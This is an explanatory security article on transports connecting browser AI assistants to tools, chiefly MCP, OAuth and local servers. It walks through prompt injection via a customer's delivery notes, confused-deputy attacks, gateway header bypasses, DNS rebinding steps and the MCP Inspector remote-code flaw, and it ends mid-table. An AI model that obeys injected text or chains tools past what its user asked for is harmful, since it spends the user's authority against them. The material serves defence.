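# How AI assistants connect to tools inside web browsers: transport designs and their security properties

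## What has to be connected before an AI assistant can use a tool in a browser?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions for a user. Several companies now build agents for web browsers. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which are whole browsers with an assistant built in. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds an assistant to a browser the user already has. To act on anything outside the model, an agent usually calls a tool, which is a function with a name, a description and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. The transport is the channel that carries the list of tools, the calls and the results between the agent and the tool's code. Engineers have built transports in several quite different ways, with different consequences for security.

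An example makes those ways easier to compare. The manager of an online shop is signed in to its admin site in a browser. A customer wants a refund, so the manager types a request for the assistant to refund order 4417, which came to £38. For this to go well, the shop's software must receive a single instruction to refund £38 and have good evidence that the manager wanted it.

### From a sentence to a refund

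A language model produces text, so it cannot itself pay anyone £38. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own." The application around the model sends it the manager's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its inputs. The application then runs the function, or passes the request to a program that can, and returns the output to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then either requests another call or writes its answer to the manager. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same loop in five steps and includes refunding lost orders among its examples of what a tool might do.

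Nearly everything the model works from in this loop is text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message (the standing instructions of a conversation), and a tool's result typically comes back as a string. So the description of the refund tool, the manager's request and whatever the shop's database holds about order 4417 all end up in one prompt. Developers can limit the damage a mistaken model can do by defining the tool carefully. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in values that the application already has. If the manager has order 4417 open on the screen, ordinary code can supply the number, and the refund tool needs no field for it. OpenAI offers this as a tip for reliable calls, but it also improves security, because a misled model cannot refund order 4418 through a tool that takes no order number.

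The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that gives applications and tools a common format for these exchanges. Its architecture document divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user interacts with. It runs the conversation with the model, controls which connections exist and enforces consent. The host also runs one or more MCP clients, each of which communicates with exactly one MCP server. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same computer or elsewhere. The full conversation stays with the host, so the server that issues refunds need not receive what the manager asked the calendar server earlier.

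The messages use JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function in another program by sending it a short structured text. The client can ask for the server's tools with a `tools/list` request. To refund the order it then sends a `tools/call` request, which in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
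  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_gbp": 38 }
  }
}
```

The server runs its refund code and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded £38.00 on order 4417." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

JSON-RPC requires the server to return the same `id` it received, so that a client with several calls in progress can match each reply to its request. The example leaves out some metadata that every MCP request must also carry, such as the protocol version and the client's capabilities. If the shop had already refunded the order, the server would set `isError` to true and give the reason as text, which the model could read and act on. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a JSON-RPC error instead.

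This request contains an order number and an amount, but no password or other sign of which manager is logged in, so any proof of identity has to be sent with it. The current MCP revision, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July, makes this clearer than earlier ones did. The two sides used to maintain a session, but now every request is independent, and any credentials a server requires belong to the request rather than the connection.

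In the Model Context Protocol, the transport determines how messages are framed and delivered, and the core protocol defines what they mean. One standard transport is stdio, in which the client starts the server as a process on the same computer and exchanges lines of text with it. The other, Streamable HTTP, sends each message as a web request. Developers may also add their own transports. The refund call therefore means the same thing on every transport, and the differences in security come from the transport and the software at either end of it.

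### What a browser keeps apart

A browser can have pages from many sites open at once, and the user has reason to trust only some of them. Browsers separate these pages by origin, the combination of scheme (such as HTTPS), host name and port. The orders page and the customers page of the shop's admin site share an origin. The shop's public storefront has a different origin because it is on another host name, and the admin site itself would have a different origin if it were loaded over unencrypted HTTP.

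The same-origin policy stops a script on one origin from reading data that belongs to another. The W3C, the web's main standards body, says in its wiki page *Same Origin Policy* that the details vary by browser feature but the common aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. The policy is narrower than that aim suggests. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that browsers block reading across origins but generally permit embedding, and let a page submit a form to another origin.

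That permission matters because of cookies. When the manager signs in, the admin site gives the browser a cookie containing a session identifier. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to the site, which treats them as the manager's. Cross-site request forgery exploits both the permission and the cookie. A hostile page in another tab contains a hidden form addressed to the admin site's refund function and a script that submits the form as soon as the page loads. If the browser attaches the manager's cookie, the server finds a valid session and issues the refund. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, from MDN's reference library for web developers, gives three conditions for the attack: the request changes something on the server, the server relies only on cookies to check who sent it, and the attacker can predict every value in the request.

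Each fix removes one of those conditions or reveals that the request came from elsewhere. The site can put an unpredictable token in its own pages and reject any request that lacks it. It can check the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, where the browser reports whether a request came from the same origin. It can also mark its cookies `SameSite`, which restricts when the browser sends them with requests from other sites, though MDN treats this only as a second layer of defense. For `SameSite`, a "site" includes all of a domain's subdomains, so a flaw in the shop's marketing blog could still expose the admin pages.

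Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) lets a site share data with another origin (Kosaka, 2018, *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*). The browser adds an `Origin` header to the request, the server responds with a header that names the origin it accepts, and the browser gives the response to the page only if that header allows the page's origin. If the request carries cookies, the server must name a specific origin and explicitly allow credentials. Before sending a request that a plain form could not produce, the browser sends a "preflight" request and continues only if the server's response permits it.

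The essay *Cross-Site Request Forgery* explains that CORS controls whether responses are shared, while forgery depends on whether the server accepts a request. An attacker who wants a refund doesn't need to read the response. A request like those an HTML form can send reaches the server whatever its CORS settings. The refund call above is better protected because it declares its content as JSON, which triggers a preflight, but this protection fails if the server also accepts the same text with a content type that doesn't trigger one, such as `text/plain`.

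A page can also display another page inside a frame, called an iframe. The framed page keeps its own origin, so a chat window could show the shop's refund form without being able to read it. The two pages can communicate through `window.postMessage`, which delivers a message to another window together with the sender's origin. The browser supplies that origin, but the receiving page has to check it. MDN's *Window* reference warns that any window can send a message to any other in the same set of nested frames. WHATWG's *Cross-document messaging*, the relevant part of the HTML standard, tells developers to check the sender's origin and then the format of the data, in case an attacker has compromised a site they trust. Senders should also name the origin they expect the receiving window to have, because the window may have since loaded a different page.

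Browser extensions only partly fit this scheme. An extension is an add-on program, and its relevant parts here are its content scripts and its background service worker. A content script runs beside a web page and can read and change it. Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*, part of Google's documentation, says that the script runs in an "isolated world", a JavaScript environment separate from the page's own. However, the page and the script share the document, and the page can pass messages to the extension through it. The service worker runs apart from the page and can use browser functions that content scripts cannot reach directly. Chrome for Developers' *Message passing* advises developers to assume that an attacker may have written any message the worker receives from a content script, because a malicious page might take over the process running the script.

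### Two ways to misuse someone else's authority

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Suppose the customer who placed order 4417 had written a request in the delivery notes for the assistant to refund three older orders too. The assistant reads the notes with the rest of the order and may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed by making the database treat supplied data strictly as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the same way. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks which parts are instructions and which are data. Training and filters make an attack less likely to work,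 but David C doubts that they will ever rule it out, and recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do if the model follows an injected instruction.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy introduced the name in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, because its permission covered that file. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for which file.

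In a request forgery, the browser is the deputy, and the hostile page uses the authority of the manager's cookie. An agent in the same browser is a more capable deputy because it can read the response and decide what to do next. It may also have access to every site where the manager is signed in. Vardanyan cites analyses by security vendors which found that AI browsers bypass the same-origin policy in this way. The agent reads a page on one site and then acts as the user on another, without any script crossing between origins. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler could be redesigned to tie each permission to the file it was for, but a model cannot reliably disregard the delivery notes once it has read them.

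### The routes a refund could take

The call to refund order 4417 could reach the shop by any of these designs:

- Remote server: the shop runs an MCP server on the internet, and the assistant sends it the call over HTTP.
- Local server: a program on the manager's own computer takes the call and forwards it to the shop.
- Extension channel: a browser extension receives the command and operates the admin page through a content script.
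- Native messaging or a debugging connection: a program outside the browser exchanges messages with an extension, or drives the browser through the interface meant for debugging web pages.
- Page-registered tool: the admin page offers its own refund function to the agent through WebMCP, a proposed browser API that Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents* introduces.
- Embedded interface: the chat displays the shop's refund form in an iframe, and the form exchanges messages with the chat application.

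Four questions bring out how these differ.

The shop has to connect the request with the manager. A cookie shows that the request came from a browser in which the manager signed in, and an origin header shows which site's page sent it, but neither shows that the manager asked for a refund.

Connecting a tool involves deciding which code and data to keep separate. The refund code may run on a remote machine, in its own process, or on a page that also loads an advertising script. Data needs separating too, because an agent that has read the shop's customer list can carry it into the next tab.

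A design determines what the assistant is allowed to do and who gives permission. The manager asked for one payment of £38, but a design might treat that as permission for this call, for all refunds or for everything the admin site can do. The permission might come from the manager, an administrator or a default setting nobody checked. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the client show the inputs before sending them. Tools may carry annotations, which are labels that describe their behaviour, such as "read-only". Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

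Another web page, a second extension or an unrelated program on the same computer may also be able to send messages to the channel the agent uses. Checking identity does not rule this out. In the forged refund, the session was genuine and the cookie was the manager's own, but the request came from a stranger's page.

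## How does an assistant call a tool on a remote server, and how does the server know whom it serves?

If the shop runs an MCP server on the internet, the assistant can refund order 4417 without using the admin page. The MCP client sends the call over HTTPS, as it would to any web service. The manager's browser may not be involved, so the call does not carry the admin site's cookie, and the shop needs another way to identify who is asking. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password.

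### One POST for each call

Streamable HTTP gives a server one address, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires the client to send every message there as a separate POST. With its headers and metadata included, the refund call looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
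MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_gbp": 38 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleAssistant",
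        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server replies with a single JSON object or with server-sent events, a web format in which the server holds one response open and adds messages to it. A slow tool can use this stream to report progress before sending its result. If the stream closes early, the server must treat the call as cancelled, and the client cannot resume it. A dropped connection could therefore leave the manager unsure whether the customer received the £38 refund, so a careful shop would make its refund tool recognise a repeated request.

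The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat information from the request body. The Model Context Protocol project added them so that a gateway, a machine that inspects traffic on its way to the server, can route and authorize calls without parsing JSON. The shop's gateway could let junior staff look up orders but block `refund_order`. Someone might try to bypass that block by naming the lookup tool in the header and the refund tool in the body. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the headers requires the server to reject any request in which the two don't match.

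Earlier versions of the transport kept a connection or session open between calls. The original design of November 2024 used a long-lived event stream for messages from the server and a separate address for messages to it. Streamable HTTP replaced this in March 2025, but a server could still assign the client a session. The client sent an `initialize` request, received an `Mcp-Session-Id` and repeated it on every later call, which tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier. Under the new revision, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project previewed in May, any copy can handle any request.

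A server may need something from the user halfway through a call. For example, the shop might want the manager to confirm any refund above £30. Its server returns a result marked `input_required` with the question attached. The client asks the manager, then resends the original call with the answer. The server can ask only while it is handling a call from the client.

Tasks that span several calls need some other form of memory. For example, if one tool prepares a refund and another pays it, the first can return an identifier such as `draft_81`, which the model passes to the second as an ordinary input. The MCP developers call this identifier a handle, and they found that it worked better than hidden session state because the model can see it and pass it between tools.

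Security specialists have disagreed about this change. The Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's parent body, describes how two conversations could end up sharing state if a developer misjudged what a session covered, so that instructions from one influenced the other. Backslash Security, a security vendor, objects that handles now appear in the conversation, where "whoever has the string can now gain access." The trade news site Forkast reports a related warning from Akamai researchers about predictable identifiers on servers shared by several customers. These warnings apply to servers that accept a handle as proof of identity. If the shop checks on every call that the token belongs to the person who created `draft_81`, a stranger gains nothing by copying the handle. Developers were also tempted to treat the session identifier as proof of identity, and removing it at least leaves the token as the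 only credential in the protocol.

### How the client gets a token

Authorization is optional in MCP, though a shop that pays out money would be foolish to omit it. The Model Context Protocol authorization specification separates the MCP server from the authorization server, the service that signs people in and issues tokens. The shop might run both or use an outside identity provider. For the first refund, the process goes like this:

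1. The client sends the call without a token. The MCP server refuses it with status 401 and gives the address of a metadata document, usually with the permission the call needs, such as `orders:refund`.
2. The client reads the document, which names the authorization server, and then fetches the authorization server's own metadata. It records that server's issuer, the web address that identifies it.
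3. The client generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the secret. It opens the authorization page in the manager's browser, sending the hash, the permission it wants and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
4. The manager signs in if necessary, reads what the assistant is asking for and agrees.
5. The authorization server redirects the browser to the client's callback address with a one-time code.
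6. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token.
7. The client repeats the refund call with the token in the `Authorization` header, and includes it in every later request.

This use of a secret and its hash is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that MCP depends on PKCE because many clients run on users' own machines, where a client cannot reliably protect a permanent password of its own. With PKCE, a thief who intercepts the code in step 5 still lacks the secret needed to redeem it.

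The address in step 3 ties the token to one MCP server. The shop's server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Otherwise, a dishonest calendar server could take the token it received from the assistant and try it at the shop. The shop's server also must not pass the manager's token on to another service, so it needs separate credentials to call a payment company. The client must send the address even if the authorization server doesn't support this feature, so the protection depends on the authorization server putting the restriction into the token.

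Permissions in OAuth are called scopes. If the assistant has a token for reading orders and tries to issue a refund, the server should reply with status 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the manager for a wider token. It should request the old scopes along with the new one so that the assistant keeps the access it still needs. As a result, a token tends to gain permissions as work goes on. A client that receives no guidance about scopes asks for every scope the server lists in its metadata.

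Scopes are also coarse. The manager asked for a £38 refund on order 4417, but `orders:refund` would cover any refund the manager's account can make. The shop has to enforce narrower restrictions in its own code, such as a daily limit or the confirmation step for refunds above £30. The token shows that the manager approved this assistant for refunds at some point, but not that the manager wanted this refund. An assistant misled by a customer's delivery notes would present the same token.

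### How the authorization server recognises an assistant

The consent page in step 4 has to show the manager which application is requesting access. OAuth was easier to set up when an application used only a few services and its developer registered it with each one in advance. An MCP client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of, and the Model Context Protocol project concluded that nobody could register every client with every authorization server.

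Its earlier remedy was Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its name and callback address to the authorization server and receives a client ID. Zhou and colleagues describe servers that accepted any callback address from an anonymous caller. An attacker can register a client on such a server under a familiar name, using the attacker's own callback address, and then send the manager a link to the shop's real consent page. If the manager agrees, the code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the process and has the secret.

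The July revision deprecates this method, though it still works for now, and prefers Client ID Metadata Documents. Here the client's ID is itself a web address, where its developer publishes a short description. Following the Model Context Protocol rules for client registration, an assistant's document might read:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
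  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly, and refuses any callback address that the document doesn't list. An attacker can no longer combine the assistant's ID with a different callback address. The Model Context Protocol proposal bases trust on the client's domain rather than on prior registration.

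That trust depends on the manager checking the domain carefully, because anyone can publish a document at a domain like `assistant-support.example` and choose a reassuring name. Desktop assistants carry a further risk. They often list a callback address on the user's own computer, where another program could pose as the assistant and collect the code. Authorization servers are supposed to show an extra warning in that case, but Zhou and colleagues found some that didn't even display the callback address.

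The revision also addresses an attack in which the client sends a valid code to an attacker's server. Suppose the manager connects the assistant to a free shipping-label server run by a criminal, who also controls the authorization server that it names. The client begins the steps above, but the criminal's authorization page redirects the browser to the shop's real one, passing along the assistant's public client ID and the hash. The manager sees the shop's real consent page and may well agree. The shop's authorization server then sends a code to the assistant's callback address. Because the client has recorded the criminal's authorization server as the one handling this sign-in, it sends that server both the code and the secret. The criminal can use them to obtain a token for the shop.

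This is a mix-up attack, and the fix comes from an existing OAuth standard, RFC 9207. The authorization server adds its issuer to the response that carries the code. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded in step 2 and discards the code unless the two match exactly, including any trailing slash. The MCP developers thought the check worthwhile because an MCP client often deals with many servers, which gives an attacker more chances to run one of them.

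The defence is incomplete for now, because clients must check the issuer when it arrives but authorization servers only "should" send it. A client rejects a response without an issuer only if the authorization server has advertised that it includes one. If the shop's provider neither sends the issuer nor advertises that it does, the mix-up still works. The developers expect to make the issuer compulsory in a later revision. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that these ideas are not new to OAuth, and that the current revision mainly spells out how they apply when one assistant deals with many organisations.

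### Where the assistant keeps the token

The access token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. Tasks that outlast the token may also need a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking the manager again. Who could steal these tokens depends largely on where the MCP client runs, which the protocol lets the assistant's developer choose.

Many assistants run the client in the vendor's cloud. The manager types into a browser, but the vendor's machine sends the POST to the shop's server and keeps the tokens. CORS doesn't apply, because browsers enforce it and no browser sends this request. A malicious page or extension on the manager's computer can't find a token there, although it might still hijack the chat session and give the assistant instructions. An intruder or a dishonest employee at the vendor might instead reach the tokens of many customers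 at once. The shop also has to let the vendor's machines reach its server, so it can't simply keep the server inside the office network.

When the client is JavaScript in a web page, the browser's rules apply, and the refund call triggers a preflight. The shop's server must respond with the assistant's origin and the headers it allows, listing `Authorization` by name because a wildcard doesn't cover it. The server must also expose the `WWW-Authenticate` header so that the page can read the directions in the 401 response. The authorization server needs similar settings for any metadata and token requests from the page. MCP separately requires servers to check the `Origin` header, chiefly to protect servers on the user's own computer, and this check must also accept the assistant's origin.

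None of those settings protects the token from other code on the same page. If the client puts the token in the browser's local storage, any script running on the assistant's origin can read it, including an advertising script or one that an attacker has inserted. Keeping the token only in memory makes it harder to find, but the token is lost when the page reloads, and a hostile script may still be able to make calls through the client while the page is open. A developer can instead keep the token on the assistant's own web server and give the page an ordinary session cookie, which in effect turns the page back into a cloud client.

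An extension is somewhere in between. Its service worker can call sites the user has granted it access to without needing their CORS permission, and ordinary pages can't read its storage. But in Chrome, content scripts can read the extension's local storage by default, so an attacker who takes over the process running a content script might reach a token kept there. Chrome's session storage for extensions is a better place for an access token because it stays in memory and content scripts can't read it unless the developer allows it. Malicious software on the computer or a bad update to the extension could expose a token in either kind of storage.

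### Why the manager has to sign in again

The manager is already signed in to the admin site but still has to authorize the client. The session cookie is stored in the browser, where a cloud client can't access it. A client in a page on another origin can't read it either, and browsers omit cookies from a script's cross-origin requests by default. Even if a cookie did arrive, the specification would still require the token in the `Authorization` header. The existing session helps only in step 4, when the authorization server may recognise the browser and skip the password.

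This separation has drawbacks for the shop and the manager. The shop must build and maintain another interface to its system, and the new server has no access to the page on the manager's screen. The server therefore has no information that order 4417 is open, or that the manager has half-finished an edit to it, unless the assistant includes this in the call. Signing out of the admin site may not cancel the token, so when an employee leaves the company, the shop may have to revoke both the token and the employee's admin site login.

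With a bearer token, the forged form from another tab fails, because browsers don't attach bearer tokens automatically as they do cookies, and the hostile page has no token of its own to send. The token can also carry far fewer permissions than the session. A cookie generally lets its holder do everything the manager can do in the admin site, including changing prices and exporting the customer list. The shop can instead issue a token that works only for orders and refunds, and can cancel it without signing the manager out.

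### What researchers found on real servers

Many servers lack this protection in practice. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 as live. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

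The researchers then examined 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of them. The researchers chose servers that supported dynamic registration and that they could test from outside, so we can infer little from that figure about servers with other arrangements. The study also predates the July revision. Still, it suggests that deprecating dynamic registration was sensible. More worrying for the shop, 81 of the 119 servers passed requests on to another service under a second OAuth arrangement, as a refund server might with its payment company. Some of those 81 required PKCE from the assistant but didn't use it when connecting to the other service.

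Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a worse figure from July, with 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacking OAuth. This count includes servers protected by fixed keys, so not all of them were open to anyone. The comparable share in the larger study is about 70%. Padilla also drew on package registries and MCP directories, and audited only 414 of 640 confirmed servers. If servers that require a login were harder to audit, the sample would overstate the share without OAuth. Many of the servers seem to have been experiments, since 41.6% of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later.

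A token controls who may call a server, but it doesn't make the server's tools safe. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous tools in the source code of 10,121 MCP servers, which offered 90,200 tools in total. They collected the code between April and July 2025 and did not contact live servers. They did not measure authentication either, but they cite other writers who say many deployments implement it only partially. Their system, SCAN-MCP, uses language models to suggest how an attacker's input might pass through one or more tools and cause harm. Ordinary code then discards suggestions that fail certain checks.

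SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. Most of the 27,123 are unconfirmed. To estimate how many were real, the researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124, or 83%. They confirmed 19 of the 20 chains. When they called only the last tool in each of those 19, none produced the harmful effect, which is good evidence that the danger came from combining the tools.

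The shop could easily build such a chain. Its refund tool might cap refunds at the order's total, while a second tool lets the assistant correct that total. Each tool looks reasonable alone, but an assistant with permission to use both could raise order 4417 to £3,800 and refund the full amount. In one real case, Zha and colleagues combined a widely used browser-automation server's functions for opening a page, clicking a button and uploading a file. Together, these could send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The vendor at first considered the report outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handled file paths.

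## Why can a web page attack a tool server running on the user's own computer?

The shop could avoid putting an MCP server on the internet by giving the manager a small program to install. The program would take the refund call from the assistant and forward it to the shop's system, using a key the shop issued. Either of MCP's standard transports can connect an assistant to a local server like this, but the transports differ greatly in who else can reach the server.

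### Starting a server or connecting to one

With stdio, the assistant's client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges JSON-RPC messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The Model Context Protocol transport specification allows nothing else on standard output, so log messages go to a separate error stream. The refund call needs no web address, headers or OAuth exchange. The server usually reads the shop's key from an environment variable, a named value that the client passes to the server when starting it.

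The operating system connects these streams to the client that started the server, so a web page cannot connect to them. But the server runs with the manager's privileges. Unless it is sandboxed, it can read the manager's documents and start other programs, so installing an MCP server is much like installing any other software. The client also needs a setting that names the program to start, and anyone who can change that setting can run any command on the computer.

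With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently and listens on a numbered port, such as 8000, so several clients can share it. An assistant that runs inside a web page needs a server like this, because a page can't start a process. Developers usually make the server listen only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1 (localhost), so that it accepts connections only from the same computer. This doesn't ensure that only the manager's own software can call the refund tool, so the server still needs a login.

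### Why localhost is not a login

The browser also runs on the manager's computer. If a script on a recipe site sends a request to port 8000, the browser makes the connection, so the request comes from that computer. The source address is the same whether the assistant or the recipe site composed the message. If the server holds the shop's key and requires no proof beyond that address, it may use the key for any page the manager has open. The server is then another confused deputy, and the attacker doesn't have to mislead a model, because none is involved.

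The simpler attack is a forged cross-site request. The hostile page sends a refund call to localhost but can't read the reply, so it has to know or guess the port, the tool's name and a real order number. A server that follows the MCP rules is hard to attack this way, because the call's JSON content type and headers such as `Mcp-Method` make the browser send a preflight request first. The browser drops the call unless the server permits it. Forgery becomes easy if the developer allows every origin in the CORS settings or lets a simple GET request trigger an action.

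DNS rebinding avoids the preflight and lets the page read the replies. The attacker changes the address behind a domain name while the victim has the page open, and the browser then treats the local server as part of the attacker's site. van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis on browser defences, sets out the sequence. Against a refund server on port 8000, and without the newer browser restrictions described below, it would go like this:

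| Step | Name lookup or request | How the browser treats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager opens `http://recipes.example:8000`. The browser looks up the name, and the attacker's name server gives a public address that expires almost at once. | `recipes.example` is an ordinary public site. |
| 2 | The browser fetches the page from that address and runs its script. | The script belongs to the origin `http://recipes.example:8000`. |
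| 3 | The script waits for the address to expire, then sends a request to its own site. The browser looks up the name again and receives 127.0.0.1. | The site has moved to a new address, as sites sometimes do. |
| 4 | The browser connects to port 8000 on the manager's computer and asks for the list of tools. | The request stays within one origin, so it needs no preflight. |
| 5 | The refund server replies, and the browser gives the reply to the script. | The page is reading data from its own site. |
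| 6 | The script looks up recent orders and calls the refund tool. | This is more traffic within the same origin. |

The browser applies the same-origin policy correctly throughout. The scheme, host name and port all stay the same, and the numerical address is not part of an origin. The attacker must serve the page on port 8000 to match the local server, normally over unencrypted HTTP because the local server has no certificate for `recipes.example`. Tenable, a security company, notes that whether the attack works also depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

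In step 4, the request's `Host` header still contains `recipes.example:8000`, because the browser sets it and the script can't change it. A server can detect the attack by checking this header for a hostname other than its own.

Attackers could use rebinding against local software long before MCP existed. Van Ieperen recounts that in 2017 the researcher Tavis Ormandy found a way to use it against Transmission, a file-sharing program whose background process took instructions over HTTP. One Transmission setting named a command to run whenever a download finished, so a web page that could change the settings could run commands on the computer.

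### The MCP Inspector

In 2025, researchers found that a malicious web page could take over the computer of anyone running the MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. The Inspector's interface is a web page on port 6274, and a proxy on port 6277 connects that page to the server under test. If the server uses stdio, the page can't start it, so it sends the proxy the command that starts the server, and the proxy runs it.

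Tenable's researchers watched the traffic and noticed that the page's request to the proxy carried no authentication. They replaced the command in the request with a harmless one that waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. In effect, anyone who could send the proxy a request could start any program with the developer's privileges. According to Tenable, the tool was downloaded more than 38,000 times a week. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, reports that the `mcp dev` command, which the official Python guide recommended, started the proxy automatically. Some developers may not have realised it was running.

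The proxy listened on every network interface, so another computer on the same network could send it a command directly. Lumelsky's team at the security company Oligo found some instances exposed to the internet. A web page could also send a command in a plain GET request, and the proxy's CORS settings accepted every origin. DNS rebinding worked too, though those settings made it largely unnecessary.

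Lumelsky's demonstration used the address 0.0.0.0. A program that listens on this address accepts connections on every network interface. The address makes little sense as a destination, but some operating systems deliver connections sent there to the local computer. In 2024, Oligo had drawn attention to browsers that let web pages send requests to 0.0.0.0. According to van Ieperen, such requests bypassed Private Network Access, an earlier scheme for restricting pages' access to private networks. Lumelsky described the flaw as 19 years old and still unpatched in Chromium and Firefox in June 2025.

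OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes the Inspector's vulnerability to missing authentication and rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10. The 0.0.0.0 flaw only made the Inspector easier to attack. Tenable's demonstration sent its request to 127.0.0.1, so a browser that blocked only 0.0.0.0 would still have left the proxy open.

A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, and Oligo reported it separately on 18 April. The public record appeared on 13 June. The advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025), credits Rémy Marot of Tenable, who probably sent the March report.

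Anthropic fixed the Inspector in version 0.14.1. The proxy now creates a random session token when it starts and rejects requests that lack it. It listens only on localhost and accepts requests only from localhost origins on the port the Inspector's interface uses. Lumelsky says the proxy also checks the `Host` header. The Inspector prints a link that already contains the token, so the added security makes almost no work for the developer. Developers can turn the token off, but only with a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY".

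A later flaw allowed attackers to bypass these checks. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes how an untrusted MCP server could send the Inspector a crafted redirect address. When the interface displayed the address, a script hidden in it ran inside the Inspector's own page and could make the proxy run commands. The origin check did not block the script because it ran from the allowed origin. Version 0.16.6 fixed how the interface handles such addresses.

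### The same mistake in other servers

Other MCP software has had similar flaws. On 2 December 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) recorded that MCP's official TypeScript development kit left protection against DNS rebinding off by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) records the same default in the Python kit and rates its severity 7.6. The default exposes any server built with either kit that runs on localhost over HTTP without authentication, unless the developer changes the setting. Apollo GraphQL's *MCP Server DNS Rebinding Vulnerability and Host Header Validation Fix* reports a related flaw in Apollo's own MCP server, with a severity of 6.8.

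On 13 June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) gave a flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases the same 9.4 rating as the Inspector flaw. Before version 0.25.0, users could list the origins the toolbox accepted but not the hosts. That version added a list of allowed hosts. Both lists still accept everything by default, because Google didn't want to break existing installations, so upgrading doesn't protect users until they fill in the lists. The server only prints a warning at startup.

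Compatibility also explains why the Python kit's component for checking incoming requests skips the `Host` and `Origin` checks if the server gives it no settings. A code comment in Model Context Protocol's *transport_security*, a page of the kit's documentation, gives "backwards compatibility" as the reason. The component still rejects any POST that doesn't declare its content as JSON, so a page can't avoid the preflight by labelling a refund call as plain text.

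### What each defence stops

The Model Context Protocol specification requires the `Origin` check, but it only recommends that local servers listen on 127.0.0.1 alone and that servers authenticate their callers. These measures protect against different attackers:

| Defence | Forged request from a page | DNS rebinding | Another computer on the network | Another program on the same computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
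| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Checking `Host` | No | Yes | No | No |
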